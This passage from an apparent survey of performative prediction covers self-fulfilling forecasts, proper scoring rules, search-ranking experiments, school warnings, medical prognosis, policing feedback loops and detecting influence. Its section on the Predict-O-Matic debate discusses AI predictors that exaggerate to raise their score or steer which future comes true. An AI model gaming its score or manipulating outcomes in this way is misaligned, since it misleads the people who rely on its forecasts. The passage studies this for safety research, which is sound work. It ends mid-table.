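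More recent simulations have more realistic users. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulate people browsing films. When the recommender offered only action and horror, the 50 simulated users came to rate those genres higher, mostly after scrolling through more than 20 pages, and tended to rate very different genres lower. The recommender's policy was fixed, so the experiment tests whether exposure changes preferences, not whether training finds and exploits the effect. Language models may also reproduce the effect because they have read about it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the trade-off between simulations and experiments on real platforms. Simulations can explore long-term effects and alternative systems, but their assumptions may not hold in the real world. Experiments on real platforms avoid that problem but are usually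 short and limited to what the platform allows.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports such an experiment on a short-video platform. The platform promoted "sleep reminder" content to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The researchers' explanation is that the campaign made the recommender show content it would otherwise have shown less, and that the recommender learned from the new data that viewers wanted this content and changed its recommendations. If so, the recommender was learning about demand that already existed, and the first term of the gradient is enough to produce the result. The experiment therefore shows that a recommender's updates can reinforce a habit on a real platform, but not that its training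 rewarded steering.

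## When several predictions would each come true

In the lending example, 75% is the only forecast for borrowers with a poor record that comes true once the bank acts on it, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. When people react more strongly to forecasts, several forecasts of the same event can each come true. A forecaster could announce any of them and be perfectly accurate, so how it chooses among them also affects what happens to everyone else.

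### How many forecasts can be correct

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for some event, and the event then has probability f(p). The forecast is correct, or self-fulfilling in the strict sense, if f(p) = p. On a graph, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve of f meets the diagonal. If f is continuous, at least one correct forecast exists, by the argument Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts that assign probabilities to any finite number of outcomes.

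If f jumps, as it did at the school's cutoff, there may be no correct forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, so no forecast comes true. A forecaster that maximized its expected score would announce 70%, the closest forecast to 90% that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

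A continuous f has only one correct forecast if its Lipschitz constant, L, is below 1. Changing the forecast by some amount then changes the event's probability by at most L times that amount, which is less than the change in the forecast. Two different forecasts can't both be correct, because the probability would have to change by exactly as much as the forecast. In the lending example, f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p for borrowers with a poor record, so L is 0.2.

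For a yes-or-no event, this condition is stricter than necessary. If raising the forecast makes the event less likely, f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once, however steep it is. More than one forecast can be correct only if, somewhere in the forecast's range, raising it raises the event's probability by at least as much.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with three correct forecasts. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the probability of a run is

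f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. Forecasts between 10% and 60% turn out too high, and those between 60% and 90% too low.

As with the earlier forecast of fleeing depositors, the result of retraining depends on the first forecast. Retraining leads to 10% from any start below 60% and to 90% from any start above it. From 50%, for example, the forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6% and then 41.0%, while from 70% they rise to 71.8%, 73.8% and then 75.9%. Near a correct forecast, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by roughly the slope of f, which is 0.4 at 10%, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. The distance therefore shrinks near 10% and 90% but grows near 60%.

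The newspaper could not tell which of the two it had reached by checking its forecasts against events, because the forecasts would be accurate in both cases. Runs follow 10% of the forecasts when it announces a 10% chance of a run, and 90% when it announces a 90% chance.

### The forecast with the best score

A forecaster that maximizes its score behaves differently. The quadratic score, a common proper scoring rule, is

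2pᵢ − ‖p‖²,

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, this equals 1 minus twice the squared loss, so the forecast with the highest expected score is also the one with the lowest deployed loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not work out which forecast would score best in the bank-run example, but the calculation is short.

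| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster's best choice is to announce that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by 5.4 points but also makes the outcome easier to predict, and the second effect is larger. The quadratic score treats runs and calm alike. The forecaster prefers a run only because, with this particular f, exaggeration can bring the risk closer to 100% than to zero.

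If the forecaster could announce only correct forecasts, it would be indifferent between 10% and 90% and would never choose 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a correct forecast between other correct forecasts never scores best. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the probabilities, so it is highest at the extremes.

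They also derive a general condition for the best forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic score, it says that unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The left side is the forecast's error, and the right side is the strength of its influence, f′(p), times the forecast's distance from even odds. In the lending example, the influence is 0.2 and the optimal forecast of 83.3% is 33.3 points from even odds. Multiplying them gives the error of 6.7 points found earlier.

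For a correct forecast, the left side is zero. The right side is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or its influence is zero at exactly that point, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes and any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If f is drawn at random from a suitably varied family of smooth functions, the probability that a best-scoring forecast is also correct is zero. The theorem does not cover forecasts that give any outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

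The problem remains even when only one forecast would come true. To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues start with a world in which every forecast comes true, so the forecaster picks the one with the best score. They then weaken the influence slightly, so that only one forecast, say 60%, remains exactly correct. The scores barely change, so the forecast that the forecaster picked before still scores higher than the correct one. For example, if f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, a forecast of 60% scores 0.52, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.92, even though the event then happens only 96% of the time.

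The error has a limit that depends on the scoring rule and is proportional to the strength of the influence. For yes-or-no events and the quadratic score, the error is at most half the Lipschitz constant, so an influence of 0.2 allows an error of up to ten percentage points. For the same influence, the limit is about 4.5 points under the logarithmic score, whose negative is the usual loss for training language models. The logarithmic score also imposes an unlimited penalty for ruling out something that happens. In the bank-run example, a forecaster maximizing this score would announce about 97% instead of 100%, and a run would follow about 94% of the time.

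### Can a better scoring rule fix this?

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can keep the best forecast's error small, at least in theory. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the event's probability is p. The error of the best forecast is f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p), provided the forecast isn't 0% or 100%. A designer who wants small errors therefore needs a G whose curvature is always much larger than its slope. An exponential function works. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as the designer likes.

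But the stakes also grow exponentially. The same small misreport lowers the expected score e^(K/6) times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. To keep the error below one percentage point when the influence is 0.2, K must be 20, and the ratio is 28. In the bank-run example, where the slope of f reaches 1.245, K must be about 125, and the ratio is about a billion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. They remark that it is unrealistic to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. An AI system trained with such a rule might be much worse at judging probabilities near 1/2.

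Even under this rule, the forecaster would favor some correct forecasts over others. Because the exponential G increases with p, the forecaster in the bank-run example would choose a forecast close to 90%, while a mirror-image rule would lead it to choose one close to 10%. To choose between these rules, the designer must decide in advance which outcome is better.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the worst-case error is at least proportional to the strength of the influence. Adding a regularization penalty doesn't help, because it makes the scoring rule improper.

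Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations with the quadratic score to estimate how large the errors might be. With two outcomes and a linear f, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, if 51% is the only correct forecast, the best-scoring forecast is 100%, and the event then happens 75.5% of the time.

With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear functions and found the best-scoring forecast in the 948 cases where the computation finished within two minutes. The average inaccuracy, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the resulting ones, was 0.100. Overstating one outcome by nine percentage points and understating each of the others by about two would give an error of this size. The median was 0.076, since a minority of large errors pulled the average up. The best-scoring forecast was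 on average 0.152 away from the correct forecast. Inaccuracy tended to be greater when the correct forecast was further from giving every outcome the same chance (a correlation of 0.41) and, somewhat less so, when the influence was stronger (0.31).

The simulated functions were random, not drawn from how people react to forecasts, so these averages are weak evidence of how large errors are in practice. Apart from degenerate cases, each function also had only one correct forecast, so the simulations measure the incentive to exaggerate but not the choice between several correct forecasts.

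### Predictors that pick among futures

In 2019, several contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, discussed what that choice might mean for a very capable predictor. Much of the discussion responded to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by Abram Demski about an AI system that makes predictions. Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a system would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and Demski restated the worry in the comments. If a system looks for predictions that will still be true after it announces them, and several exist, it has to select one, even if only at random, and its selection determines what will happen. The system might not select the self-fulfilling prophecy that society already relies on. Money, for instance, is valuable because everyone expects it to stay valuable, and a prediction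 could disrupt that expectation.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, raised a related concern about sequence predictors, which predict the next observation from earlier ones. If people see the predictions, only a self-confirming one can be correct, and users who don't understand the world very well have no idea what it might be. It may be far from what would have happened without a prediction. Suppose newspaper readers' reactions always make the risk of a bank run one percentage point higher than the published forecast, up to a maximum of 100%. Every forecast up to 99% is then one point too low, and only a forecast of 100% is correct, even for a bank that nobody would otherwise have doubted.

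Maxwell replied to this kind of worry with the example of a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued. The analyst realises that publishing this opinion would lead investors to sell, which would make it false, and so looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step, and that fitting a model to data does not by itself make a learning algorithm take it.

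Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the disagreement to the type of training. Maxwell was thinking of a fixed dataset, and Finnveden of a system whose loss depends on what happens after it makes a prediction. Developers might believe they were doing ordinary supervised learning when they were doing something closer to reinforcement learning. Finnveden expected that an algorithm that tried random changes until something worked would learn to find fixed points. The bank-run example suggests otherwise, because trial and error favours the forecast with the best score, which in that example is a false claim of certainty.

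A system can also reach a self-fulfilling prediction without any search or further training. A follow-up by Maxwell, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a scenario in which users ask a system the same question repeatedly. Each new answer accounts for how people will respond to the previous one, until the answers stop changing. In the bank-run example, the answers would follow the same path as retraining, and the first answer would determine whether they settled at 10% or 90%. Two systems with access to each other's predictions could reach a self-fulfilling prediction together, even if neither has any information about itself.

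### Leaving the choice to chance

Treutlein and Hudson answer part of the worry by distinguishing a system that ends at a self-fulfilling prediction from one that optimizes which prediction to end at. They describe the difference as a game. A forecaster chooses the forecast, p, and tries to match the event's probability, q. Another player chooses q and tries to match f(p). If both move at the same time, the forecaster has to treat q as given, and the equilibria are exactly the correct forecasts. If the forecaster moves first and knows how the other player will respond, it can choose p for its effect on q and will choose the forecast with the best score.

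A learner with a stop-gradient is like a player who treats q as given. Any forecast it settles on is correct, but it never compares the correct forecasts with each other. Which one it reaches depends on its starting point and on details of the algorithm. It may never settle, since a forecaster that alternated forever between 10% and 90% would also have low regret in the bank-run example.

Treutlein and Hudson consider such a system safer than a score-maximizer because its reports are honest and it does not choose among forecasts to serve an unwanted goal, such as making the world more predictable. Its developers could also try to ensure that there is only one correct forecast and that it is safe. A prediction market has a similar advantage if it publishes an average forecast in which each trader has little weight, because no trader gains much by exaggerating. In the lending example, 100 equally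 weighted traders would reduce the overstatement from 6.7 percentage points to about 0.05.

But training can still settle on a harmful prediction even if nobody optimized the choice. In the bank-run example, every starting forecast above 60% leads to a 90% risk of a run. A newspaper that trained its first model on quiet years would probably start with a low forecast and end at 10%. One that began publishing during a panic might start above 60%, and its accurate forecasts could then keep the risk at 90% long after the original cause of the panic had gone. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that systems with a stop-gradient could have bad consequences, and they think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence.

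The choice may also be less arbitrary than it seems. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Vanessa Kosoy describes a system that predicts either A or B in each round. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The system assumes that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often B occurs and predicts B with that frequency. If it predicts B in half of the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them, so its estimate rises and it predicts B more often. In the long run, it predicts B every time because that prediction fulfils itself more reliably, even though nothing in the system's design favours B.

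How much this matters depends on how the system learns. If it replaces its estimate each round with one based on a large batch of new outcomes, the share of A predictions halves about every 69 rounds. Kosoy's system learns from its whole history, one outcome at a time, so each new outcome changes its estimate less as the history grows. The expected share of A predictions halves only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Over any realistic period, chance events in the first few rounds would matter far more than the difference in reliability.

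Maxwell offered a prize for a clear account of what could go wrong and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut, who argued that a system's belief about how it chooses among self-fulfilling predictions can itself be self-fulfilling. Suppose the newspaper's system comes to believe that "the machine at the newspaper" always announces the highest correct figure. Asked about the bank, it concludes that the machine will announce 90%, that readers will react, and that the risk will therefore be 90%. It announces 90% and is right. Accurate forecasts like this could never be evidence against the belief. In Bunthut's own example, the machine favoured the prophecy that would lead to the most paperclips. The argument doesn't explain why a system would adopt a harmful belief of this kind instead of a harmless one, so it shows that the problem is possible without showing that it is likely.

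Developers who want to use a system only where only one forecast would come true need to know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has made yet. In the bank-run example, the probability of a run rises faster than the forecast only for forecasts between 30% and about 77%. If a newspaper had always published forecasts below 30%, its records would show only weaker reactions and no evidence that a forecast of 90% would also come true.

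## What has been measured in deployed systems

To measure how strongly predictions influence outcomes, researchers need similar cases that received different predictions for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They can create such cases with an experiment or find them on either side of an arbitrary cut-off in a system's rules. Few studies of deployed systems have done either. An experiment on web search found a large influence on clicks, while a study of school warnings found a smaller effect that may be zero. The best-known results on medicine and policing come from calculations and simulations, which show how influence can distort data and evaluations but don't measure how strong it is in any real hospital or city.

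### Clicks on search results

A search engine puts the pages it predicts will be most useful at the top. People tend to click on the top results, partly because they see them first and partly because they trust the ranking. Click records alone are not enough to determine how much of a page's popularity comes from its position. This question mattered in a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results.

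Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how a search result's position affects clicks, without access to Google's systems. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page on the user's computer. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random, such as leaving the page alone, swapping the first two results or swapping the first and third. It hid the page while it worked, usually for about 40 milliseconds, so users never saw the original order first. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 of these, leaving out each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected their behaviour. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

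On unaltered pages, Google's first result received 43% of the clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension moved it to second place, and to about 16% in third place. Because the extension chose the arrangement at random, the drop must be due to position, not the page or the searcher's needs. Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and putting ads and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

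Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so a top result's popularity is poor evidence that the engine ranked it correctly. An engine that ranked pages by their clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with, and Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt conclude that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. Quality still mattered, since Google's own first choice received more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there.

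The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample was not representative. However, the Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks among British users when a result moved down two places. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured responses to occasional changes that users apparently did not notice. If an engine always put worse results first, people might trust its ranking less, and position might have less effect on their clicks.

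The effect of position also differs between kinds of list. *Performative Power* (2022) uses figures from an earlier, non-experimental study of search advertising, which estimated that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average. In the Google experiment, being first instead of second increased clicks on the top result by about 79%.

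### Warnings in schools and job centres

Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023. Each year the system estimated each middle-school pupil's probability of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores and family income. Counsellors used the estimates mainly to decide which new high-school pupils to help first. If the help works, a high-risk label makes a pupil more likely to graduate, so the warning is self-defeating.

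*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used a regression discontinuity design to separate the effect of the label from the risk that had led to it. The system gave each pupil a score between 0 and 1, with a margin of error that was about 0.03 for nearly everyone. It labelled pupils high risk if the score plus the margin was below 0.785, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. A pupil with a score of 0.754 was high risk, while one with 0.756 was moderate risk. Two such pupils have almost the same prospects, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at this cut-off would be due to the label. The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using only pupils within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the lines.

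| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates suggest that the warnings helped, but both are also consistent with no effect. Farina and Perdomo cite the study as showing a jump in graduation at the cut-off, but these intervals don't support so firm a conclusion. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cut-offs. A pupil with a score of 0.3 would have been high risk under any plausible rule, so the comparison doesn't show how the label affected that pupil. It also can't explain why the effect was small. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no firm rules for acting on the scores, and nobody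 systematically recorded what help the pupils received.

The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Schools acting on the warnings could have caused some of this error, but most of it must have had some other cause, because it was much larger than the estimated effect of a label. White pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 0.35, and non-White pupils with the same rate had scores closer to 0.6. These gaps of about 45 and 20 points are larger than even the top of the confidence interval for the label's effect.

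The system also retrained on outcomes it might have influenced, but only after a long delay. Each new model used the five most recent groups of pupils whose graduation results were known. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders used pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores are available from 2013–14 onwards, so three of the five groups already had scores. If the warnings helped those pupils, the new model would underestimate the risk for similar pupils who received no help.

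Rodemann and colleagues consider a similar use of predictions in job centres, in a hypothetical case where the German employment service tries out a model in Bavaria before using it nationwide. The model predicts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and those people get priority for scarce training places. If the training works, they find jobs sooner than the model predicted. The service then has to use data from Bavarians whom the model has already affected to judge how it will perform across Germany.

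The researchers applied their mathematical bounds to German labour records from 1975 to 2017, which contained over 60 million rows before processing. The bounds depend on m/n, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the number whose data changed because of the predictions. Assigning more people to job training therefore makes the trial less informative. In practice, m would be hard to measure, because an employment office does not know which trainees would have found a job anyway. A navigation company, by comparison, can see which drivers changed route.

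### How a harmful medical model can look accurate

Hospitals often judge a prognostic model by its AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the model gives a better forecast to a randomly chosen patient who survived than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every survivor above every patient who died gives an AUC of 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are wrong.

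In a hypothetical hospital, two equally large groups of patients all receive treatment. In the first group 80% survive, in the second 40%, and a model forecasts exactly these rates. Two thirds of the survivors come from the first group, and three quarters of the patients who die come from the second. If one survivor and one patient who died are picked at random, the survivor has the better forecast with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The forecasts are tied with probability 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 5/12. Ties count half toward the AUC, which is therefore 1/2 + 5/24, or about 0.71.

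If the hospital now withdraws treatment from the second group because the model predicts poor survival, and survival in that group falls to 20%, the first group will account for 80% of the survivors and the second for 80% of the deaths. The model's AUC improves to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, even though a fifth of the patients in the second group die who would have lived with treatment.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. One of their examples concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a hospital reserves the therapy for patients whose forecasts are good, who tend to be those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They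 die sooner, and the difference between the two groups grows. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC, even without extreme treatment effects.

These experiments used no patient data, so they do not show how common such harm is. But doctors do use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment for patients with a poor outlook. Whether this harms patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them, which cannot be determined from the score's accuracy.

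A useful warning can lower the AUC. Suppose the hospital responds to the forecast of poor survival by giving the second group extra care, and survival in that group rises from 40% to 70%. The groups' survival rates are then so similar that the AUC falls to 0.57, little better than guessing. A manager who relied on the AUC would withdraw this model and keep the one that cost lives. Fybish and Susnjak describe an everyday version, in which a hospital arranges follow-up care for patients who seem likely to be readmitted. Each readmission that the care prevents makes the warning look like a false alarm.

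A falling AUC is not evidence that a warning is useful. In Wisconsin, the AUC was 0.80 in use, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.86. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. A rough calculation from these rates and the group sizes suggests that if the high-risk label had raised the graduation rate of pupils who received it by 4.8 percentage points, the AUC would have fallen by only about 0.02.

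An evaluator has to know how doctors treated patients before the model was deployed to interpret a change in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities for a simple case in which doctors previously treated two groups of patients alike and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Earlier practice | Who gets treatment under the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
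| Treat everyone | Patients with good forecasts | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Patients with good forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients with poor forecasts | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients with poor forecasts | Harm | Benefit |

The reasoning is that the model changes only one group's treatment. In the first row, patients with good forecasts still receive treatment, so a wider gap between the groups must mean the others are doing worse. The researchers offer the table for checking models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial. For new models, they recommend giving randomly chosen caregivers access and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

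A calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with actual rates, would have revealed a change in both hospital examples. The model forecast 40% survival for the second group, but 20% survived in one example and 70% in the other. The researchers prove that a model calibrated on the old data can stay calibrated in use only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves patients' outcomes must therefore lose some calibration. Regulators' guidance may make such a model look faulty because, according to the paper, American and European plans for monitoring medical AI focus mostly on predictive performance.

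Updating the model removes this warning sign. After the harmful policy, a retrained model forecasts 20% survival for the second group, which is accurate and appears to justify withholding treatment. After the useful policy, it forecasts 70%. If the hospital gives extra care only to patients with forecasts below 60%, the second group will lose the care after one update and regain it after the next, like the pupils at the school whose help always worked.

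A model can also keep a hospital from learning that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital uses a model to rule out ECMO for patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improves enough to help these patients, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of them receive ECMO.

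The same obstacle to learning exists even when a forecast does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction may change only how an outcome comes about. If a patient would have died even with treatment, withdrawing it does not change the result, but the death provides no evidence about whether the treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using cases in which doctors treated patients despite a poor forecast. Such cases are informative but probably atypical, since doctors may have continued treatment because those patients looked stronger than the forecast implied.

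### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

In policing, predictions can distort the data without changing the amount of crime. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, uses records of past incidents to predict where crime will occur. Officers go to the areas with high predictions, and their records of the crimes they find there become training data. Crimes in other areas are less likely to be recorded.

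Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and return the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Each colour's share of the balls is the system's estimate of that neighbourhood's share of crime, and ideally matches the true share.

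If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the estimate settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on early luck, rather than reliably approaching one half. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols between them is equally likely. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second, although that neighbourhood has only 52% of the crime.

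This would happen very slowly. If both neighbourhoods started with equal numbers of balls, and ignoring chance fluctuations, the second neighbourhood's count would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before it received 90% of the patrols. In practice, the initial police records would matter much more than the difference in crime rates. The process speeds up if old incidents drop out of the data, because the total stays small and each new incident counts for more, so systems that train only on recent records are more exposed to it.

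Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations based on police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and the drug-use estimates implied that the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. Each ball in the urn had a 1% chance of disappearing after each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first region's share approached 100%. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because these reports do not depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first region 59.9% of the patrols in the long run, which is closer to 56.7% but still too high.

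Their correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the police had a 90% chance of going to an area, the program ignores a crime they discover there with probability 90%. In the other area, which had a 10% chance, it ignores a discovered crime with probability 10%. More generally, let p be the chance of a patrol in area A, and let a and b be the rates at which officers find crime in areas A and B. The program then keeps discoveries at the rates

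p × a × (1 − p) in area A, and (1 − p) × b × p in area B.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the new records reflect the ratio of a to b regardless of where the patrols went. Survey statisticians use a related method, weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample.

The correction changes only the program's input, so a police department could apply it to software it cannot modify. The researchers tested the correction in year-long simulations of PredPol, which they retrained each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The predicted shares fluctuated around the right values with the correction, but without it they varied widely between runs and did not approach those values.

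The correction accounts for where officers go, but not for what they choose to record there. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents' reports match the true crime rates and that patrols do not deter crime. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their solution may not work under those conditions. They show how a feedback loop could arise in police data and how to remove it in a simulation, but they do not measure how large the loop is in a working police department.

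### Estimating influence from logged predictions

The policing correction requires a record of how likely each area was to get a patrol. A bank can similarly log its forecasts and use them to fit the kind of model Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, which predicts outcomes from both features and forecasts. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies when such a model correctly estimates the effect of a forecast the bank did not make.

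Complete logs are not enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes if the prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose the bank has used only the stable model, and 75% of borrowers with a poor record default, as forecast. In the coin formula, the data show only that μ + 0.25ε = 0.25, which many pairs of μ and ε satisfy.

| Record's own effect, μ | Forecast's influence, ε | Default rate after a 75% forecast | Default rate after a 50% forecast |
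|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 75% | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 50% |

The forecast has no influence in the first row, while in the last row the record would be meaningless without the forecast. More loans under the same model would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not help the bank choose between the rows. For that, the bank needs cases with the same record but different forecasts.

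Randomly varying forecasts makes it possible to measure how strongly they influence outcomes. Suppose a bank forecasts a 70% chance of default for a random half of a group of borrowers and 80% for the other half, and sets loan terms accordingly. If the strength of the influence, ε, is 0.2, the default rates will be 74% and 76%. The bank can recover ε by dividing this two-point difference by the ten-point difference in forecasts. It would need about 3,750 borrowers in each half for the difference in default rates to reach twice its standard error. Some systems already randomize their predictions for other reasons, such as protecting privacy, and their logs could be used to make the same measurement.

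Rounding predictions can make their influence on outcomes measurable without randomization. If the bank sorts borrowers into a few risk bands, two people with nearly identical features can receive different terms because they fall on either side of a boundary. If the underlying risk changes smoothly across the boundary, a jump in default rates there shows the effect of the different terms. The Wisconsin study relied on the same idea.

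Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out that the effect of forecasts on outcomes can also be detected when the deployed model is more complicated than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose default risk would rise in a straight line with debt if the bank made no forecasts, but the bank's model produces a curve with many bumps. If the default rates have bumps in the same places, the forecasts must have caused them. This inference depends heavily on the straight-line assumption. If the risk would have bumps even without forecasts and the model has learned them, the bank will wrongly conclude that its forecasts caused them.

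The extra error from ignoring influence depends on how different the new model is from the old one. If influence has a constant strength α, and d² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, the extra squared error is α²d². For the bank's first offline model, this is 0.2² × 0.2² = 0.0016, the loss from inaccuracy found earlier. A small update would add much less error, so a developer may see little sign of influence until making a large change.

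A simpler goal is to detect whether a model has any influence on the data. Ordinary methods for detecting changes in a data stream do not reveal whether the model or something else caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. The test groups cases by a feature, assigns a prediction to each group and switches the predictions after a set number of cases. It then checks whether cases of a particular kind become more common while they receive a particular prediction. An outside cause, such as a recession, is unlikely to change direction each time the predictions switch.

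The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on datasets to which they had added feedback effects. It detected strong influence well, and longer periods between switches helped it detect weaker influence. Detection became less reliable as more cases received the deployed model's own predictions, so a company would have to give many people arbitrary predictions to get a clear answer. Although the researchers set the significance level at 1%, the method reported influence in up to 20% of runs that had none, depending on the settings.

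The method also compares the start of each period with its end, so it is suited to effects that build up over many later cases. If each of the bank's forecasts affected only its own loan, the default rate would change as soon as the predictions switched and then stay constant until the next switch. The method could miss this effect, but comparing randomly varied forecasts would reveal it.

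## Language models: fixed corpora, model-written text and training on user reactions

Developers train a language model in several stages, and its outputs can influence the training signal in only some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages behind ChatGPT. The company takes a base model trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals rate the responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Some developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to forecast events.

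| Training stage | Source of the signal | Can the model's outputs influence it? |
|---|---|---|
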